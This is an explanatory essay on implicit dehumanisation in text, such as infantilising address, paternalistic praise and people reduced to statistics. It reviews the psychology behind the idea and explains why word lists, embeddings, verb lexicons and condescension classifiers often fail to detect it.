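# Implicit dehumanisation that word lists and embeddings miss

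## What is implicit dehumanisation, and does it deserve the name?

Dehumanisation means perceiving or treating people as less than fully human. Historians and psychologists know it best from overt cases, such as Nazi pamphlets that described Jews as parasites, or racist descriptions that likened Africans to apes. Implicit dehumanisation denies people full human standing through wording or the choice of what to mention, without openly hostile or degrading terms. For example, a care worker may speak to a retired judge as if to a toddler, or a newspaper may cover the opening of a home for disabled people without mentioning anyone who will live there.

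A program can often find explicit dehumanisation by its vocabulary. Implicit dehumanisation has no distinctive vocabulary, so it helps to establish first which human qualities are missing when a text portrays someone as less than human.

### Animals, machines and minds

The psychologist Nick Haslam complained that most writers on dehumanisation had never explained what "humanness" was. His review, *Dehumanization* (2006), based its answer on ordinary people's judgements. In three studies, participants rated personality traits on whether each is unique to humans and whether it is an aspect of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively correlated, so people seem to hold two separate ideas of humanness. One covers what sets humans apart from animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher thought. The other covers what humans are fundamentally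 like, whether or not animals share it, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own.

In what Haslam called animalistic dehumanisation, a person is seen as lacking the uniquely human traits and so looks like an animal, coarse and ruled by appetite. Because people think of these traits as developing late, the same denial can make an adult look childlike. In mechanistic dehumanisation, a person is seen as lacking human nature and so looks like an object or a machine, inert, cold, passive and easy to replace. Haslam found the best examples of this form in medicine and technology, where standard procedure crowds out the individual patient. Animalistic dehumanisation comes with disgust and contempt, but the mechanistic form comes with indifference, and an indifferent writer has no reason to use angry words.

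The related idea of denial of mind is more useful for understanding condescension. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a dog, a frog, a robot and God. Each survey concerned one capacity or judgement, such as which character was better able to feel pain or make plans. The researchers extracted two dimensions from 2,399 completed surveys. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency is the capacity to decide and act, including self-control, planning, memory, thought and telling right from wrong. Respondents rated adults high on both, and God high on agency but low on experience.

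Gray and colleagues concluded that people tie agency to responsibility and experience to rights. Respondents thought characters with more agency were more deserving of punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum, against 0.22 for experience). They also said they would find it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

This helps to explain how infantilisation, the treatment of adults as though they had the abilities or standing of children, can be so warm. A person who talks to an old woman as if she were four recognises that she feels hunger, fear and pleasure, and so should be treated gently, but denies her agency, the capacity to weigh things up, decide, and answer for the result. Gray and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* lists how strongly each capacity went with experience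 and with agency. Hunger went almost wholly with experience (0.97, against 0.15 for agency), while pride (0.71 for experience and 0.69 for agency) and embarrassment (0.70 and 0.65) went almost equally with both. So people who deny an adult agency may also deny her the feelings connected with dignity, although the survey did not test that.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-dimension picture premature, since it may describe how people tell one kind of being from another rather than how they understand mental life. The picture is still useful as a rough guide to which part of a person's mind a text leaves out.

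Philosophy supplies one more tool. Objectification means treating a person as a thing, and Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, divided it into seven notions:

- instrumentality: using the person as a tool
- denial of autonomy: treating the person as unable to direct their own life
- inertness: treating the person as lacking agency, and perhaps activity
- fungibility: treating the person as interchangeable with others
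- violability: treating the person as something one may break or break into
- ownership: treating the person as something to buy or sell
- denial of subjectivity: treating the person's feelings and experience as something one can ignore

People sometimes speak of objectification when only one item on Nussbaum's list is present, though usually several occur together. The list is finer-grained than Haslam's two forms, and it allows for treatment that is objectifying in one respect and considerate in another, as in her example of parenthood. Parents almost always deny young children autonomy, but few treat them as inert, and nearly every society condemns parents who violate a child's body.

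### Six sentences without a hostile word

The invented sentences below show six kinds of case. None contains an insult, a mention of an animal or a word that a reader would flag as hateful.

| Case | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Infantilising address | "Shall we pop our cardigan on, sweetheart, and then we can have our pudding?" (a care worker to a woman of 82) |
| Paternalistic praise | "It is so inspiring that Daniel, who uses a wheelchair, does his own shopping." |
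| People as a statistic | "The county took in 4,000 refugees in March, up 12 per cent on February." |
| People as a security problem | "Police will add evening patrols when the refugee families move into the hotel." |
| Omission | "The architect, the director and the mayor explained how the new care home will work." |
| Official processing language | "Case 4471 has cleared intake and is ready for transfer." |

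The care worker's question allows for the woman's comfort and appetite but leaves her little room to refuse. Researchers call this way of speaking elderspeak. Nobody finds it inspiring when a forty-year-old accountant buys his own milk, so the praise of Daniel makes sense only if the writer expected very little of him.

The refugee figure may be accurate, and the county treasurer needs it, but it presents refugees as interchangeable, which Nussbaum calls fungibility. The patrol sentence is almost the reverse of infantilisation, because it presents the families as agents who might do something but leaves out their experience, such as whether they are frightened of the hotel or of the neighbours. The care home sentence leaves out the future residents altogether. The last example has a file number in place of a person, and the only thing that can happen to it is the next step.

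A single sentence is seldom enough to show whether a text dehumanises someone. Nussbaum gives the example of someone who rests their head on a lover's stomach, using him as a pillow. There is nothing wrong with this if he consents and is treated as more than a pillow in the relationship as a whole. Similarly, a case number is merely a label if the file goes on to record what the applicant said, wants and fears, but not if the number is all the file records about her.

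It also matters whether a text speaks *to* people or *about* them. The woman with the cardigan hears the question and can, at least in principle, object to it. The residents of the care home may never read the article that left them out, but its readers will form a picture of them from it. A well-wisher might praise Daniel to his face or to others. One exchange can also include both kinds of text. An AI assistant might be perfectly polite to a benefits officer while drafting a letter that reduces the claimant to a reference number, and a check on how the assistant treats its user would miss the problem.

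Quotation further complicates text about people. Nussbaum distinguishes how one character in a novel objectifies another from what the text as a whole does. Similarly, a journalist may quote an official's phrase about "clearing the backlog" to show what is wrong with it.

### Disrespect, stereotype or dehumanisation?

An obvious objection to calling all this dehumanisation is that children are human. Someone who talks to an 82-year-old as if she were four is still treating her as a human being, and as one of the kinds people cherish most.

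The psychologist Harriet Over makes this point in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), which also disputes the broader claims that people see the victims of group violence as similar to non-human things and that seeing them this way makes it easier to harm them. Babies are one counterexample, because nobody credits them with refinement or complex beliefs, yet their parents are devoted to them. Nazi propaganda is another, because the texts that called Jews parasites also called them swindlers, thieves and deceivers, and animals cannot be swindlers. Over suspects that Haslam's list of human traits is partly a product of the questions he asked. If he had asked how humans differ from angels, his participants might well have named greed, laziness and spite, which people readily attribute to groups they dislike.

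On Over's view, much of what looks like subtle dehumanisation is ordinary favouritism towards one's own group, plus stereotypes about others. That fits some of the six sentences fairly well. The remark about Daniel rests on a stereotype about what disabled people can do, and the remark about patrols rests on one about refugees and crime. Neither seems to require any belief about who is human. Older work also supports keeping the concepts separate. Haslam's own review describes Susan Opotow's research on how people come to see others as outside the group to which fairness applies. Opotow discussed condescension, a cold focus on efficiency, and the habit of seeing others as objects or as non-existent, but she listed these as milder relatives of dehumanisation rather than kinds of it.

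Defenders of the concept reply that dehumanisation was always meant to be a matter of degree. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accused Over of attacking a straw man, because psychologists measure it by degree and do not assume that anyone sees the victim as entirely non-human. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, explained how degrees could work. Many categories have a prototype, or most typical member, which other members resemble more or less closely. A penguin, for example, is a bird but not a typical one. "Human" may be a category like that, with several dimensions: belonging to the species, a complex mind, spontaneity, the capacity to suffer, and goodwill towards others. A person can be close to the prototype on one dimension and far from it on another.

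This answers much of the objection about children, because the harm lies in the mismatch between the treatment and the person. The sentence still treats the woman of 82 as a human who can suffer, but it denies her some of her complex mind. Said to a four-year-old, it denies nothing, because four-year-olds do lack adult judgement. Nussbaum's argument supports this. One can deny a small child autonomy and still treat the child as mattering for its own sake, but she thinks treating an adult that way requires recognising the adult's autonomy.

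Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also made a large concession. They wrote that before anyone calls the denial of some human trait "dehumanisation", researchers should show that it goes together with a reluctance to count the person as human in the basic sense. Otherwise it would be simpler to call it a denial of emotions or mental capacities. That test looks hard to pass for a cheerful sentence about a man's shopping.

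Over's answer to the replies, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020), proposed experiments to settle the matter. One concerned the well-known finding that people attribute complex, uniquely human emotions more to their own group than to others. Researchers had argued that this could not be mere favouritism, since it held for unpleasant emotions such as guilt. Over pointed out that guilt is unpleasant to feel but makes people behave better, so attributing it to one's own group is a compliment. Over therefore proposed testing complex emotions that are antisocial, such as hostility. A later reassessment, *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, describes a study of this kind by Enock and colleagues, which supported Over. Once the researchers took account of how kind or unkind each emotion was, participants attributed the kind ones to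 their own group and the unkind ones to the other. This seriously weakens one line of research on subtle dehumanisation, but it bears less directly on the denial of agency and does not concern the wording of texts.

Of the six sentences, the name seems to fit the case number and the refugee figure best, since Haslam based the mechanistic form on settings much like these. For the cardigan and the shopping, "denial of agency" is more exact, and "dehumanisation" is defensible only if it can come in degrees. Over's account is probably stronger on the patrols, because only a human can be a suspect. "Implicit dehumanisation" is a convenient label for the whole set, and the set is worth studying whichever side is right. The woman who would rather leave her cardigan off has the same complaint whether it is called dehumanisation or disrespect, and software that misses it has the same flaw either way.

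### Word lists, embeddings, language models and annotators

Attempts to find such sentences often use a lexicon, which in this field means a list of words with fixed ratings. A lexical measure is a score that a program computes from a lexicon. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) uses a lexicon of 20,000 English words, each rated from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). "Love" and "happy" are near the top and "nightmare" is near the bottom. The program looks up the words of a passage and averages their ratings. In the sentence about Daniel, a word like "inspiring" would tend to raise the average.

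An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence. A program computes the numbers from a large collection of text so that words or sentences used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can then calculate how close "refugees" is to, say, a group of words for vermin. Older embeddings give each word the same numbers wherever it appears, while newer ones adjust the numbers to the surrounding sentence.

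A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Today's AI assistants are large language models with further training. In *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (2026), Baes, Raszewski and colleagues asked an older and simpler model, BERT, to fill in the blank after "Women deserve to be". Its suggestions included "happy" and "protected". After further training on posts from incel forums, where men blame women for their own lack of relationships, its suggestions included "killed". Any list of pleasant and unpleasant words would detect that change. "Protected" also deserves attention because, although it is a kind word, somebody other than the women does the protecting in that sentence. One completion proves very little about a model, however.

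An annotator labels texts according to written instructions, usually so that researchers can train a program on the labels or check its output against them. Two annotators read 918 short passages for *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) and marked each one "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". They worked from definitions and made-up examples, which determine much of what annotators can find. Both examples of denied agency were insults to intelligence ("He is as dumb as a rock"), and a comparison with an animal or an object counted only if it was intended to cause harm. An annotator who followed these instructions would probably answer "No" to all six sentences above.

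## Why do word-association and embedding tests miss what a sentence says of people?

Mendelsohn and colleagues' 2020 framework was the first attempt to measure dehumanisation by computer on a large scale. To study how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015, they collected 93,977 paragraphs containing a label such as "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". They took four components of dehumanisation from psychology and looked for signs of each that a program could count. In the table, valence is how positive a word is, and dominance is how much power it suggests.

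| Component | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Average valence of the words in a paragraph |
| | The writer's attitude to the group, according to the verb |
| | Average valence of the 500 words closest to the group's label |
| Denial of agency | Share of verbs that present the group as active |
| | Average dominance of the 500 words closest to the label |
| Moral disgust | Closeness of the label to words for impurity |
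| Vermin metaphor | Closeness of the label to words for vermin |

These measures can track change over decades. They are much worse at judging a single sentence, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic.

### How the scores come about

The simplest score, paragraph valence, is the word average described earlier. For *n* rated words, where *v(w)* is the rating of word *w*, it is:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(w_i)$$

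The people who rated the lexicon's words had given "transsexual" 0.264, "homosexual" 0.333 and "gay" 0.388, but "heterosexual" 0.561 and "woman" 0.865. A paragraph would have scored lower just for mentioning gay people, so the researchers removed the labels before using the lexicon.

The measures of closeness use embeddings. A program called word2vec learned these from the whole newspaper, using the words that occur within ten words of each other, and the researchers trained a separate set for each year. They measured the closeness of two embeddings **u** and **v** by cosine similarity:

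$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' size. For the short lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the top is 4 and the bottom is 5, so the similarity is 0.8. The maximum is 1, and the similarity is about 0 for unrelated lists. Real embeddings often have around 300 numbers.

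For the neighbour scores, the program finds the 500 words most similar to a label such as "gay" and averages their valence or dominance. For disgust, the researchers averaged the embeddings of more than thirty words and word stems, such as "sin" and "pervert", and measured how similar each label was to that average. They did the same with "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches" and a few other words. They left out "mouse" because word2vec gives a word one embedding for all its meanings, and most uses of "mouse" in the newspaper did not refer to vermin.

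This works well for slow change in a large body of text. In 1986 the words closest to the LGBTQ labels included "promiscuity" and "bestiality", and in 2015 they included "equality" and "couples". "Gay" moved away from both disgust and vermin over the thirty years, but "homosexual" did not, and after 2000 it moved closer to disgust. Few daily readers of the newspaper would have noticed these near-synonyms diverging. Averaging over thousands of paragraphs also reduces the effect of random mistakes about individual ones.

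The researchers checked the embedding measures against human judgement. For each measure, they chose 120 paragraphs from the two extremes of its ranking, and three crowd workers rated each paragraph. The ratings supported the measures of valence, disgust and vermin, but not dominance. Raters saw no significant difference in agency between the paragraphs with the highest and lowest dominance scores (p = 0.19, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05). The two measures of agency also gave conflicting results for LGBTQ people as a whole, since the one based on verbs fell over the thirty years while the one based on neighbours rose. Condescension denies people agency, so the framework is weakest on the quality that matters most in the example of the woman with the cardigan.

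### The word-embedding association test

The best-known embedding test dates from 2017. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The embedding version needs four lists. Two contain target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects. The other two contain attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word *w*, the program computes how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

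$$s(w,A,B) = \underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

It then compares the two target lists and divides by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\underset{x\in X}{\text{mean}}\,s(x,A,B) - \underset{y\in Y}{\text{mean}}\,s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\text{std dev}}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

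To test whether chance could explain the result, the program pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in other ways, and checks how often the difference is larger than the original.

The method recovers real regularities in how a culture writes. Flowers were closer to the pleasant words than insects were, with a *d* of 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. Names typical of European Americans were closer to those words than names typical of African Americans (1.41), and young people's names were closer than old people's (1.21). In a related calculation across fifty American occupations, the link between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation.

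But these regularities are properties of the corpus, which here was 840 billion words of web text. Caliskan and colleagues noted that the "subjects" of their experiments were words, not people. Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter about an old woman named Ethel. The test can show that names like hers are further from pleasant words in embeddings trained on web text, but the result is the same whether the letter is respectful or insulting, because the test doesn't use the letter. The letter is also far too short to train embeddings on.

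A researcher could instead average the existing embeddings of the letter's words. Mendelsohn and colleagues did this with paragraphs when they chose examples of disgust and vermin for their raters, and it was good enough to find the extremes. However, the embeddings still reflect the words' associations in the larger corpus. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier version of the 2017 paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) imagined a program that rates film reviews this way. Replacing a European American name in a review with an African American one would lower the score, although the reviewer's opinion had not changed.

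### Who consulted whom

An inspector visiting a care home reads in its records, "The nurses consulted the residents." The residents appear as people whose opinion is worth asking for. Swapping the two nouns gives "The residents consulted the nurses", which presents the nurses as the ones with the answers. Both sentences may be true, but only the first shows the inspector that the staff ask residents what they think.

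A word average is the same for both sentences because it adds up the same ratings and divides by the same number. Co-occurrence counts in a ten-word window are also the same. Each sentence has only five words, so all of them fall within one window, and either sentence adds one to the count of "nurses" appearing near "residents". Some programs give more weight to words that are closer together, which changes the numbers a little, but the counts still do not show who consulted whom, and predication, meaning what a sentence says of someone, depends on that.

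A large corpus makes up for some of this. If thousands of articles describe how nurses bathe, feed and move residents, the embedding of "residents" will be near other words for people in care. It would probably be in much the same place if the articles described residents complaining about how nurses bathe, feed and move them.

### Kind words and bad news

In one paragraph from 2005, the speaker grants that children can receive love from gay couples, but calls a married man and woman the ideal. Its positivity score was 0.765, among the highest in the collection, because "love", "ideal" and words for family have high ratings. Mendelsohn and colleagues listed this score as a mistake. They also listed the score of 0.776 for a paragraph about a woman whose friend could not visit her father's house because he was gay. The paragraph describes discrimination, but its score was high because "mother"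 is rated 0.931 and "father" 0.812.

The opposite problem arises when a newspaper reports violence. A 1991 report that a student had pleaded guilty to fatally stabbing a gay man scored 0.364. The researchers did not count this as an error, and the score is fair for the event, but it does not measure what the reporter thought of the victim. Embeddings have the same problem. In 1999, after the murder of the gay student Matthew Shepard, the words closest to "gay" in the embedding were more negative than in almost any other year. A newspaper that reports attacks on a group can therefore score worse than one that ignores them.

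This is why kindly worded condescension scores well. People who talk down to others often use words of affection, praise and family, which raters like most. If a brochure called the residents of a care home "our family of little treasures", nearly every word would raise the average. The words are patronising only because they refer to adults, and the average doesn't reflect whom they refer to. Toxicity filters, which the next section discusses, have a similar weakness with ableist remarks.

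Quotation causes another kind of error. Mendelsohn and colleagues deliberately kept quotations in, reasoning that a newspaper chooses whom to quote. This makes sense for studying what the newspaper exposed its readers to, but it means that a hostile politician's words count in the same way as the journalist's. When crowd workers rated the attitudes in the text, the gap between the most and least dehumanising paragraphs was largest for people mentioned, smaller for people quoted, and smallest for the author. So the scores seem to reflect mainly attitudes that the newspaper was reporting.

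These measures can't score the omission of a group, because the program begins by collecting paragraphs that contain a label for that group. If an architect, a director and a mayor explain a new care home in an article that never mentions its residents, the program doesn't collect the article. Adding a thousand such articles would barely change the score for "residents".

The researchers also removed all numbers from the text before training the embeddings. This routine step turns "4,000 refugees" into "refugees" and "Case 4471" into "case", which removes the most obvious sign that a writer is counting or filing people.

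### Reading the verbs

Connotation frames partly solve this problem. A verb can carry an opinion, as *Connotation Frames* (2015) points out. "x violated y" presents x as the wrongdoer and y as a victim who had something worth protecting. Rashkin, Singh and Choi asked crowd workers about 1,000 common verbs, using five simple sentences for each verb and three workers for each sentence. Their lexicon rates the writer's attitude to the subject and the object separately. For "attack", the rating is −0.6 towards the attacker and +0.23 towards the victim. A word average would count "A violently attacked B" against B, and the separate ratings avoid that error.

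An extension of this lexicon labels nearly 2,000 verbs by the agency they give their subject. Someone who searches has high agency, and someone who waits has low agency. Swapping the nurses and residents now changes the result, because the program credits the verb to its subject. But it credits only the subject, so "The nurses consulted the residents" adds nothing to the residents' agency, even though it implies that their judgement is worth seeking.

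Ratings of power cover both parties. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), annotators judged whether the subject of a verb has more power than its object, as a firefighter does over the boy he rescues. This comes closer to capturing paternalism, in which the less powerful person is often treated kindly. Ratings of attitude are less useful here. "Protect" scores +0.73 towards its object, so a text in which staff often protect residents would appear warm towards them, and it probably is, but it may still not be respectful.

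The extra precision leaves less data to analyse. Mendelsohn and colleagues could use only triples of subject, verb and object in which an LGBTQ label was part of the subject or object, and to measure attitude they also needed the verb to be in the lexicon. "Homosexual" yielded just 39 triples in 2015, so they had to combine the results into five-year periods. Newer software recovers some of the lost data. *Riveter*, which *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applied to Wikipedia articles, identifies which person a word like "she" or "they" refers to and adds those sentences to that person's score. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) had already used context-dependent embeddings to adjust a verb's scores to each use before adding them up for each person.

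Mendelsohn and colleagues also found sentences that the original frames get wrong:

- Opponents of gay marriage had been unable to prove that it harmed them. The program found "gay marriage" as the subject of "harmed" and scored the writer's attitude as −0.87.
- The US Supreme Court decided in 1986 that the Constitution does not protect private homosexual relations. The program missed the "not" and scored the attitude as +0.73.
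- A writer mocked a candidate for saying that letting gay people into the military could "strengthen Al Qaeda". The program took "gays" as the subject of a flattering verb and scored +0.70, so it treated an accusation of helping terrorists as praise.

Better grammatical analysis could fix the first two problems. *RELATIO* (2021) uses semantic role labelling, in which a program marks who acts, who or what the action affects, and whether the sentence contains a negation or a word like "might". These labels still don't show who has agency in the psychological sense. In one of the paper's examples, "Millions of Americans lost their unemployment benefits", the Americans are labelled as the agent, though they presumably did not choose to lose anything.

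Mocking someone else's claim is harder to detect, and so is condescension. Daniel, the wheelchair user in the invented example, does his own shopping, so he is the subject of an active verb and might well get a high agency score. The insult is in the writer's low expectations, which no verb expresses. In the care worker's question about the cardigan, the subject is "we" and no word names a group, so the program has nobody to score.

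### A test on incel forums

Baes and colleagues published an extended version of the framework in May 2026, based on 10.3 million posts from incel forums. They used BERT instead of word2vec and trained it further on each year's posts from 2018 to 2024. They also added a measure of mind denial, for which they averaged the embeddings of 326 words for thoughts, feelings and perceptions into a single point, or centroid. They took distance from this centroid as a sign that forum members were denying a group's mental life. They replaced the list of vermin with a second centroid, made from common animal names, and then compared 60 terms for women with 39 terms for men.

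Terms for women scored slightly higher for dehumanisation overall than terms for men. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.033). The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the difference, ran from −0.01 to 0.21, which just included zero. Disgust, animal likeness, mind denial and agency denial showed no reliable difference when measured separately, and the gap between women and men did not change reliably over the years.

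The result is surprising for forums notorious for misogyny. One explanation is that incels dehumanise men as well, including themselves. Baes and colleagues cite a study of dehumanising metaphors on one such forum, in which about 52 per cent were aimed at women, 27 per cent at incels and 21 per cent at other men. The other explanation is that the measures missed much of the misogyny. The researchers say that their scores do not capture threats, newly invented insults or the way a story is told, and that the embedding measures cannot distinguish endorsing a remark from quoting it or making it ironically.

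Mind denial is also hard to measure with embeddings because writers have to name the feelings they say women lack. In one post that the study reproduces, the writer complains that women have "Zero empathy or compassion". Words like these would tend to pull the embedding for women towards the centroid for minds, moving the score in the wrong direction. The study cannot show how much of the small difference comes from men's share of the abuse and how much from errors like this.

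### Embeddings that change with the sentence

BERT's embeddings are of the newer, contextual kind, which improves on word2vec. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) used a program to swap the subjects and objects of sentences. BERT and GPT-2, another early language model, then gave a word different embeddings depending on its role, even though the surrounding words were the same. So a contextual embedding of "residents" can reflect whether the residents were asking or answering, which a word2vec embedding cannot.

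Researchers can lose this sentence-level detail when they average the embeddings. Baes and colleagues averaged all of a word's embeddings from a given year into one, because earlier work had found that such averages represent a word's general meaning better, and because they wanted to compare years. But this again produces a single embedding for the word, and averaging over thousands of posts largely removes the details of any one sentence.

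An alternative is to give each sentence its own embedding. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 models that do this. They took pairs of sentences that meant the same in different words, such as "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program then altered one sentence in each pair so that it looked similar but meant something else, for example "The tiger bites the snake". A good model should place the original closer to the true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The models failed to do so in about 21 per cent of cases with swapped roles and about 29 per cent of cases with an added or removed "not". The test is deliberately hard, since the paraphrases share few words with the original, and the best model did far better than the worst. Newer models may do better still. But a monitor that confused "staff ignored her complaint"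 with "staff did not ignore her complaint" anywhere near that often would be of little use to an inspector.

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found a similar weakness by measuring surprisal, which is how unlikely a word is under a model, given the words before it. Replacing a noun with a different one raised surprisal more than swapping the two nouns did, and the swap had no effect on surprisal in the smallest version of GPT-2. Today's large language models are far more capable, but asking one to judge a sentence is a different method from measuring the distance between two embeddings.

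Even if an embedding represented every role and every "not" correctly, researchers would still need something to compare it with. They can list vermin, but it is much harder to list reference phrases for surprise that a disabled man has done his shopping, because the same words about a toddler would be ordinary praise. Embeddings may be more useful for comparing two outputs of the same model when the prompts differ only in one fact about the person, such as a disability, because each output can then be compared with the other.

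## Can software detect kindly worded condescension about people?

A program that can learn from passages labelled by annotators does not need a list of condescending phrases. How well this works depends partly on whether the annotators agree on what counts as condescension. This section covers text *about* people, such as news reports and discussions of job candidates. Text that addresses people directly raises other problems.

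### Warm but incompetent

In 2002 the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed the stereotype content model. It holds that people judge a group on its warmth (whether it has good intentions) and its competence (whether it can act on them). Many stereotypes are favourable on one and unfavourable on the other. Respondents tended to envy rich people, whom they saw as competent but cold, and to pity older and disabled people, whom they saw as warm but incompetent. Psychologists call the second attitude paternalistic prejudice. Later work by some of the same researchers linked pity both to helping a group and to neglecting it.

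Glick and Fiske introduced the closely related idea of benevolent sexism in 1996 to describe attitudes that flatter women while assuming they need looking after, such as the belief that men should cherish and protect them. People who agree with openly hostile statements about women also tend to hold these attitudes, which is one reason to be suspicious of BERT's output, mentioned earlier, that women deserve to be "protected".

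### Seven kinds of condescension in the news

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) presents a dataset of 10,637 paragraphs from news stories published in twenty English-speaking countries between 2010 and 2018. Each paragraph contained one of ten keywords, such as "homeless", "refugee", "disabled", "women" or "in need". Annotators looked for patronising and condescending language (PCL), which shows superiority or pity towards a group, often with kind intent. They did not count open insults, or grim descriptions of situations that really were grim.

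The annotators sorted the condescending passages into seven categories. The examples come from the dataset's own guide to them.

| Category | What the writer does | Example | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations | Offers help or grants rights from above | "They also have the right to love" | 1,307 |
| Compassion | Dwells on suffering in flowery language | "smuggled across the searing Sahara and discarded in the streets of Europe" | 888 |
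| Presupposition | Assumes something about the group without evidence | "elderly or disabled people who are simply unable to evacuate" | 347 |
| Authority voice | Speaks for the group or tells it what to do | "Accepting their situation is the first step to having a normal life" | 327 |
| Metaphor | Softens a hardship with a figure of speech | "Poor children might find more obstacles in their race to a worthy future" | 319 |
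| Shallow solution | Presents a small charitable act as a cure | "combat homelessness by curling up in sleeping bags for one night" | 302 |
| The poorer, the merrier | Admires people for their hardship | "her mom is disabled and living with her gives her strength" | 64 |

The invented remark about Daniel, the wheelchair user who does his own shopping, belongs in the last row. So does another of the guide's examples, "refugees are wonderful people", which credits millions of strangers with a virtue because of what has happened to them.

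Two annotators read every paragraph and marked it as condescending, borderline or not condescending. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.61 when the researchers left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline. In 590 cases one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none, so a third person decided. That is a lot of direct disagreement for a dataset with only 995 condescending paragraphs, and a program trained on these labels also learns from the doubtful ones.

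The passages marked as condescending were also unevenly spread, with 600 in paragraphs about homeless people, 250 in those about disabled people and 102 in those about immigrants. This doesn't fit the stereotype content model neatly, since respondents in that research tended to see homeless people as neither warm nor competent. The reason may be that so much news about homelessness is about charity.

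### How well detectors do

Scores for these programs need some explanation, and a recent system makes a convenient example. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, trained BERT on most of the dataset and tested it on 1,046 paragraphs they had held back, of which 105 were condescending. The program flagged about 92 paragraphs and was right about 52 of them. Precision is the share of flagged paragraphs that really are condescending (0.565), and recall is the share of condescending paragraphs that the program flags (0.495). F1 combines the two:

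$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The program's F1 score was 0.528 out of a maximum of 1. Low precision or low recall lowers F1. Accuracy would have been misleading, because the program was right 91 per cent of the time, and always answering "not condescending" would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers also used the held-back paragraphs (the development set) to choose the program's settings, so the score on entirely new text might well be lower. They planned a Mandarin version too, but their scores are for English only.

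This is a modest system, and others had beaten it four years earlier. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) describes a competition in which 77 teams trained programs on the dataset and used them to label new paragraphs. The winners combined several copies of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and reached an F1 of 0.651. A single RoBERTa with standard training scored 0.491, and 35 teams failed to beat it. The organisers had removed borderline paragraphs from the test, which probably made it easier than labelling real news.

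Oddly, RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.706 in the 2020 study. This seems to be partly because the earlier test contained more condescension. Random guessing had a precision of about 25 per cent in that test, so about a quarter of the paragraphs must have been condescending, compared with fewer than a tenth of the whole dataset. If a program finds the same share of the condescending paragraphs and wrongly flags the same share of the others, false alarms make up more of what it flags when condescending paragraphs are rarer. On these figures, that alone would lower RoBERTa's F1 to about 0.55. An employer or newspaper whose texts are seldom condescending should expect more false alarms than a published score suggests.

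Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built PclGPT, a condescension detector, from LLaMA 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained it first on about a million Reddit posts, many of them chosen because they contained one of 379 condescending words and phrases, and then on labelled examples. It scored 0.811 on *Don't Patronize Me!*, but this was a macro F1, which averages the F1 for condescending paragraphs with the F1 for the rest. The F1 for the rest is nearly always high because most paragraphs are not condescending. If 9.5 per cent of the test paragraphs were condescending, the winning system of 2022 would also have had a macro F1 of about 0.81. PclGPT may therefore be no better than its predecessors, although it did beat RoBERTa (0.774) in the researchers' own comparison.

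GPT-4, given a definition of condescension but no training on the dataset, had a macro F1 of 0.543. Always answering "not condescending" would score about 0.475 if 9.5 per cent of the texts were condescending. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so this result is a poor guide to what they can do.

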